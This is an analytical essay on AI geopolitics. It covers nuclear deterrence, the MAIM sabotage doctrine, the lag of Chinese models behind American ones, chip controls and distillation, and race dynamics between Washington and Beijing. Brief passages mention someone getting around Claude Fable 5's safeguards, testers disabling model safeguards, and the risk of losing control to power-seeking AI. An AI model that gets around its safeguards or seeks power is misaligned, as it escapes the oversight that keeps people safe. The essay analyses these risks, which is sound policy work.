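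Nuclear weapons protect a country less against a rival that becomes much richer than against one that invades. A follower could threaten nuclear war to stop an invasion, and the leader would probably believe it. The same threat would hardly be believable if foreign companies had taken the follower's export markets or the leader's economy had doubled again. Without invading anyone, the leader could win allies with money and technology and, in Forethought's scenario, claim most of the resources in space. North Korea is secure, but it is not considered a great power. Fearon's argument is therefore strong evidence that no country will be able to dictate to all the others, but weak evidence against an ordinary unipolar order.

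### Sabotage before the lead is complete

A country that expects to fall permanently behind has a reason to act early. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a strategy on this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain sole control of a superintelligence, its rivals would threaten to sabotage the project. They might begin by secretly spoiling the training of its models, then launch open cyberattacks and finally bomb its data centres. Each government would know that the others could do this, so none would try to gain sole control.

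Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think such threats would work because the data centres that train the best models are too large, and give off too much heat, to hide easily underground. They add that most AI companies have poor security and that a powerful state could cut off supplies of advanced chips for months or years. MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence mainly in timing, since a nuclear power promises to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would wreck the project before anyone could use the result. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran from building a bomb.

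Rivals would first have to know that the project was close to success. In 1949, American and British aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet atomic test, but some senior officials in Washington still didn't want to believe it. The Modern War Institute essay points out that superintelligence will probably leave no such trace. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks that once AI was doing all the research, the final stage might take only days or weeks, too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, and that governments could agree to inspections of data centres. They add that poor information would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM.

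It is also hard to say what should trigger an attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford observes that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line because nobody can mistake a nuclear attack. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that the proposal as written falls short of the usual conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a believable threat. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at the point where a huge number of AI systems develop the next generation without human help. They also think a vague line can work. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

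The power grid example is weaker than it looks, because an attack on a grid is plainly hostile even if nobody knows exactly how much damage would bring a nuclear response. AI research is ordinary business, and companies are automating it bit by bit. In May 2026, Anthropic's models wrote most of the company's new code, while people still chose the problems. An outsider would struggle to tell when human contributions had stopped mattering.

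Even a clear threat of sabotage might not deter a government from pursuing superintelligence. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND note that a government that gives in loses its project, and one that ignores the threat loses much the same thing if the sabotage succeeds. It may as well continue and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the project would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Even if deterrence failed, rivals could remain in contention by repeatedly sabotaging the project, but they would have to succeed every time against a target that was learning from each attack.

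Those attacks could escalate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the arrangement would depend on the threat of missile attack and become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that states avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Governments would find this difficult, because the same protection keeps out spies and thieves. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against whatever AI-enabled weapons a rival might produce.

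In reply to worries about escalation, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the race itself creates the danger and that agreed warnings and inspections would reduce it. They are probably right that a government convinced it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent would consider sabotage even if no one had named such a policy. But this motive depends on the belief that superintelligence could overcome nuclear weapons, which Fearon denies. If he is right, a follower's deterrent will survive and it has much less reason to attack, but if he is wrong, it has a strong reason to attack while it still can. The follower has some way to resist domination in either case, so the two arguments together make a stronger case than either does alone.

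The combination is less reassuring about war. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. A government could therefore attack a data centre in a nuclear-armed country to prevent a first strike that was never technically possible.

### Two powers or several

These arguments apply to different numbers of countries. Adoption favours states with broad industries and plenty of engineers. Nuclear weapons protect every state whose arsenal could survive an attack, including some with hardly any AI industry. Sabotage requires good spies and hackers, or missiles, but not good AI. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, with its weak AI sector, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work.

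Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, argues that middle powers could build competitive AI industries. Governments increasingly see dependence on American or Chinese AI as a weakness and are paying for domestic alternatives. High military spending could help, as it once helped Silicon Valley. The European Union, Israel, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Ukraine all have growing industries building AI for both civilian and military use. If investors lost patience with the cost of the most advanced models, attention might shift to cheaper open ones. Smaller countries could then compete on how well they used AI, as Ding's theory would suggest.

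Bego reports that venture-backed defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised about $7.7 billion in the first ten months of 2025, more than double the total for 2024. The large American technology companies spent over $300 billion on data centres and other infrastructure in 2025, roughly forty times what the start-ups raised. Bego accepts that the United States and China remain firmly in the lead, and her forecast leaves out AGI. It also concerns the market for AI, and a country can have a successful AI industry without being a great power.

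A middle power might do well if good models are cheap and adoption matters most. If the largest computing budgets decide the outcome, only the United States and China can now compete for first place, and the number of leading powers depends on whether China can stay close behind the United States. Russia could then keep its independence through its nuclear weapons, but it would have little influence over how the other two used AI.

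## Whether the American lead over China lasts, and whether a national project could extend it

### The gap in months

On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best American models on sale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on a broad index of tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which came out 93 days before 3 December. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, but the increase doesn't mean that Moonshot was falling further behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until the next release. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), which puts the lag at launch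 at 52 days.

Other testers find longer gaps. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs Chinese models on its own servers and compares them with earlier American ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese company's model, released in June, performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. The research group Epoch AI publishes similar comparisons in *Open-weight models*.

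| Chinese model | Tests | Lag behind American models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | General | 4.3 months | Raschka |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | General | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Hacking | About 4 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | General | 3.1 months | Raschka |
| GLM-5.3 (tested October 2026) | Hacking | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
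| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | General | 2.1 months | Raschka |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or the test's questions can end up in the training data. CAISI's results show the same pattern. GLM-5.2 slightly outscored Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a public set of science questions, 91.4% to 90.9%, but scored 42% to Opus's 61% on a programming test that CAISI keeps private. The science test is also so easy for current models that it barely separates them.

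A short average lag can hide a large gap in a skill that matters to armed forces. In July 2026, British and American government testers jointly asked the Chinese model Kimi K3 to exploit known flaws in the Chrome browser (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The Decoder reports that the leading American models gained full control of the target, the most severe level of attack, in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capability.

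America's lead over China in AI has neither disappeared nor clearly grown in the nearly two years since January 2025. That month, DeepSeek's R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, and it looked as if China might soon catch up. Judging by Raschka's figures, the lead seems to have shrunk since R1, while *How far behind are open models?* finds that it was smallest around then. Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Those averages compare open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, but most of the leading open models were Chinese.

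So far, copying has roughly kept pace with whatever advantage American companies get from using AI in their own research. That is evidence against a runaway lead, but it has two limits. If progress speeds up, the same lag in months becomes a larger gap in capability. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026, a four-month lag was about equal to the difference in capability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released to the public. Anthropic offered its Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, and in CAISI's tests it was far better at exploiting software flaws than the best publicly available models.

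### Chips, distillation and Anthropic's case for a longer lead

The gap in compute is much larger. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, cites an estimate that Huawei, China's best-known maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Google and Amazon also make chips, which adds to the American total. If compute were all that mattered and Chinese companies had only Huawei's chips, their models would surely be more than a few months behind.

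Anthropic attributes the difference to two workarounds. The first is getting American chips by smuggling them or renting them abroad. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models in Southeast Asian data centres. The second is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese companies collect these outputs through thousands of fraudulent accounts with American AI companies. Anthropic argues that if Washington stopped both workarounds, the United States could have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The lead would then reinforce itself, because more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms.

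A lead of that size would fall within the range of one to three years that Aschenbrenner thinks could be decisive in war. Anthropic expects milder benefits, mainly more influence over the rules for AI and a stronger position in talks with Beijing. It describes a continuing contest, not a race with a finish line, in which China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply abroad.

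Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and nearly everything Anthropic recommends would weaken its Chinese competitors or help American firms sell AI abroad. That doesn't make its figures wrong, but the 12 to 24 months come from a scenario about good policy, and Anthropic gives no calculation linking the size of a cut in China's compute to a number of months.

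People disagree about how much compute matters, even within Anthropic. In May the company wrote that most gains in AI had historically come from using more of it. In December its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the gains of recent years, though he still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If better algorithms matter most, chip controls are a weaker barrier than Huawei's output suggests, because algorithms are easier to copy than chip factories. Anthropic answers that researchers need compute to discover the algorithms. That is a good reason to expect the leader to find them first, but a much weaker reason to expect that others will be unable to use them a few months later.

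A new US rule provides a better test. Since 19 November 2026, it has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, including those outside China. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out before the rule took effect. If access to American chips has been keeping Chinese companies close behind American ones, and the government enforces the rule, the next generation of Chinese models should arrive noticeably later.

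### What China can do from second place

Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* disputes that the United States can lock in its advantage. Rhodium agrees that export controls keep China's computing power well below America's, but argues that China has responded by competing on adoption, with cheap open-weight models that are nearly as good as the best. Under its 2025 "AI+" plan, the Chinese government wants AI agents, applications and devices to reach more than 70% of the economy by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Rhodium considers these targets vague and hard to measure.

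China can also retaliate, because it dominates the supply of critical raw materials, magnets and batteries, without which American companies would struggle to build robots and self-driving vehicles. Rhodium considers China the only country with a credible path to making nearly everything AI requires by itself, from minerals to finished devices. America's dominance in AI chips depends on manufacturers and equipment suppliers in Asia and Europe, so Washington can't tighten controls very far without its allies.

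Export controls can also drive customers away. Days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, someone found a way around its safeguards, and export controls then forced the company to shut off access for all users. Rhodium reports that the episode made businesses and middle powers more wary of closed American models, which suppliers can withdraw at any time, unlike open-weight models that customers have already downloaded.

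Rhodium's argument is strongest about trade and manufacturing, but it is a weaker reason to think chip controls don't matter. Companies need chips to run AI as well as to train it, so a country short of compute will find it harder to use AI agents across most of its economy. As Ding's theory implies, China could gain a great deal from models three months behind America's. But if the lag grew to two years during an intelligence explosion, adopting AI well might not make up for it.

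### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that the government go beyond restricting exports and start a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. Aschenbrenner had made a similar case that June. He wanted the United States to compete fiercely for superintelligence, partly because a comfortable lead would let it slow down at the critical moment to work on safety. He thought the country could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.

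A national project might extend the lead mainly through secrecy. Rivals can't distil a model that they can't query, and a government could protect its laboratories better than most companies do. It could also pool chips that are now divided among competing firms. But if it withheld its best models from the market, American industry couldn't use them, and taxpayers would have to replace the revenue that now pays for much of the American build-up in compute. Withholding the models would slow China at most to the extent that its progress now depends on access to American models.

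Washington hasn't followed the model of the Manhattan Project. The Trump administration has promised to remove regulatory barriers for private AI companies and to promote exports of American AI. It has also allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government determined to reach AGI first would be unlikely to do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. According to Rhodium, however, the White House has begun to influence who gets access to models with dangerous hacking skills.

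### Whether China is racing

The case for a national project depends on the premise that China has one or soon will. But *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, finds that AGI doesn't guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley, though it is becoming a higher priority for Beijing. The report adds that it may never guide China's AI community in that way.

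Chinese laboratories and officials stress different goals. In July 2026 Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, told employees in a memo that the company was still committed to AGI, and Rhodium notes that DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories have the same goal. At a world AI conference in Shanghai that year, China presented its aims as using AI in every industry and helping poorer countries close the digital divide, according to the editors' note that opens 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of another CNAS report. The editors add a strategic motive, writing that the United States can turn the world's dependence on its software, payments and satellites into a weapon, and that the spread of Chinese AI could break this monopoly.

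These aims suggest that the Chinese government wants independence and markets more than it wants to race to superintelligence, though some Chinese companies also want AGI. But public statements are poor evidence of secret plans, and Anthropic points out that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China doesn't yet appear to be racing but might start if it believed that the United States was. Some of CNAS's advice could give Beijing that impression, since it recommends that Washington rehearse ways to stop China from developing AGI and prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first.

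### Defeat, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues think a race would expose the United States to three dangers: China might win, the race might lead to war, or humanity might lose control of the AI. The risk of defeat is the weakest reason for the leader to hold back, since a country with far more compute than its rival is more likely to win. War is a more serious danger, because AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so both sides could expect to win the same war, and because a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims.

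Losing control of advanced AI would hurt the winner of a race as much as the loser. Racing governments would have less time for safety research and less reason to share it, and the least cautious project might finish first. The likelihood of losing control remains controversial. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

A race could make governments reckless, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose two governments are competing to build advanced AI, and each can work carefully or hastily. A careful winner has a 5% chance of losing control of its AI, and a hasty winner has a 20% chance. If both make the same choice, they are equally likely to win, but a hasty government beats a careful one nine times out of ten. If each considers the other's victory as bad as losing control, haste is always the better choice. It raises a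 government's chance of winning and keeping control from 47.5% to 72% against a careful rival, and from 9.5% to 40% against a hasty one. Both therefore choose haste, which leaves each with a 40% chance of a safe victory instead of the 47.5% it would have had if both had been careful.

Now suppose that each government considers its rival's safe victory 90% as good as its own. Each would then do best to be careful if it trusted the other to be careful, although haste would still be slightly better against a hasty rival. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how the choice can depend on whether leaders believe that AGI brings domination. CNAS argues that it would not do so automatically, because a country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power at a reasonable cost. A government that accepted this would have less reason to risk haste.

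Anthropic also thinks a close race is bad for safety, but draws the opposite conclusion and wants a lead so large that American companies have time to be careful. Aschenbrenner makes a version of this argument. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might attack before the United States finished building superintelligence, and that Washington might not use its lead to improve safety. They also warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power in the United States.

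### Slowing down together

Some proposals would avoid a race by agreement, placing the most advanced AI research in a single international project modelled on American plans of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. Such a project would concentrate power in one institution without giving it to one country. Rendall and colleagues expect it to face many of the obstacles that have long hindered international control of atomic energy. Governments would have to accept close monitoring, and better algorithms might eventually let others build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. Rendall and colleagues consider joint research on AI safety more achievable, because it would help whoever built superintelligence first to keep control of it.

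In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that American law require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block dangerous training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Companies could adopt these rules without merging or waiting for a treaty. But the delay is about as long as the lag Raschka measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so if Chinese companies didn't also wait, one delay could use up most of the American lead in public models. If the lead were 12 to 24 months, the United States could delay several times and still be ahead.

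Both countries would lose less from the delay if the United States reached an agreement with China. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, they discussed AI and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, CNAS reports. That commits neither country to any limit. Rhodium thinks that fear of AI-enabled hacking is leading both governments towards similar rules on who may use the most powerful models, and might even lead to a serious dialogue on safety. The same fear is prompting calls in Washington for tighter controls on China, and Beijing is ready to respond by restricting the materials that American industry needs.
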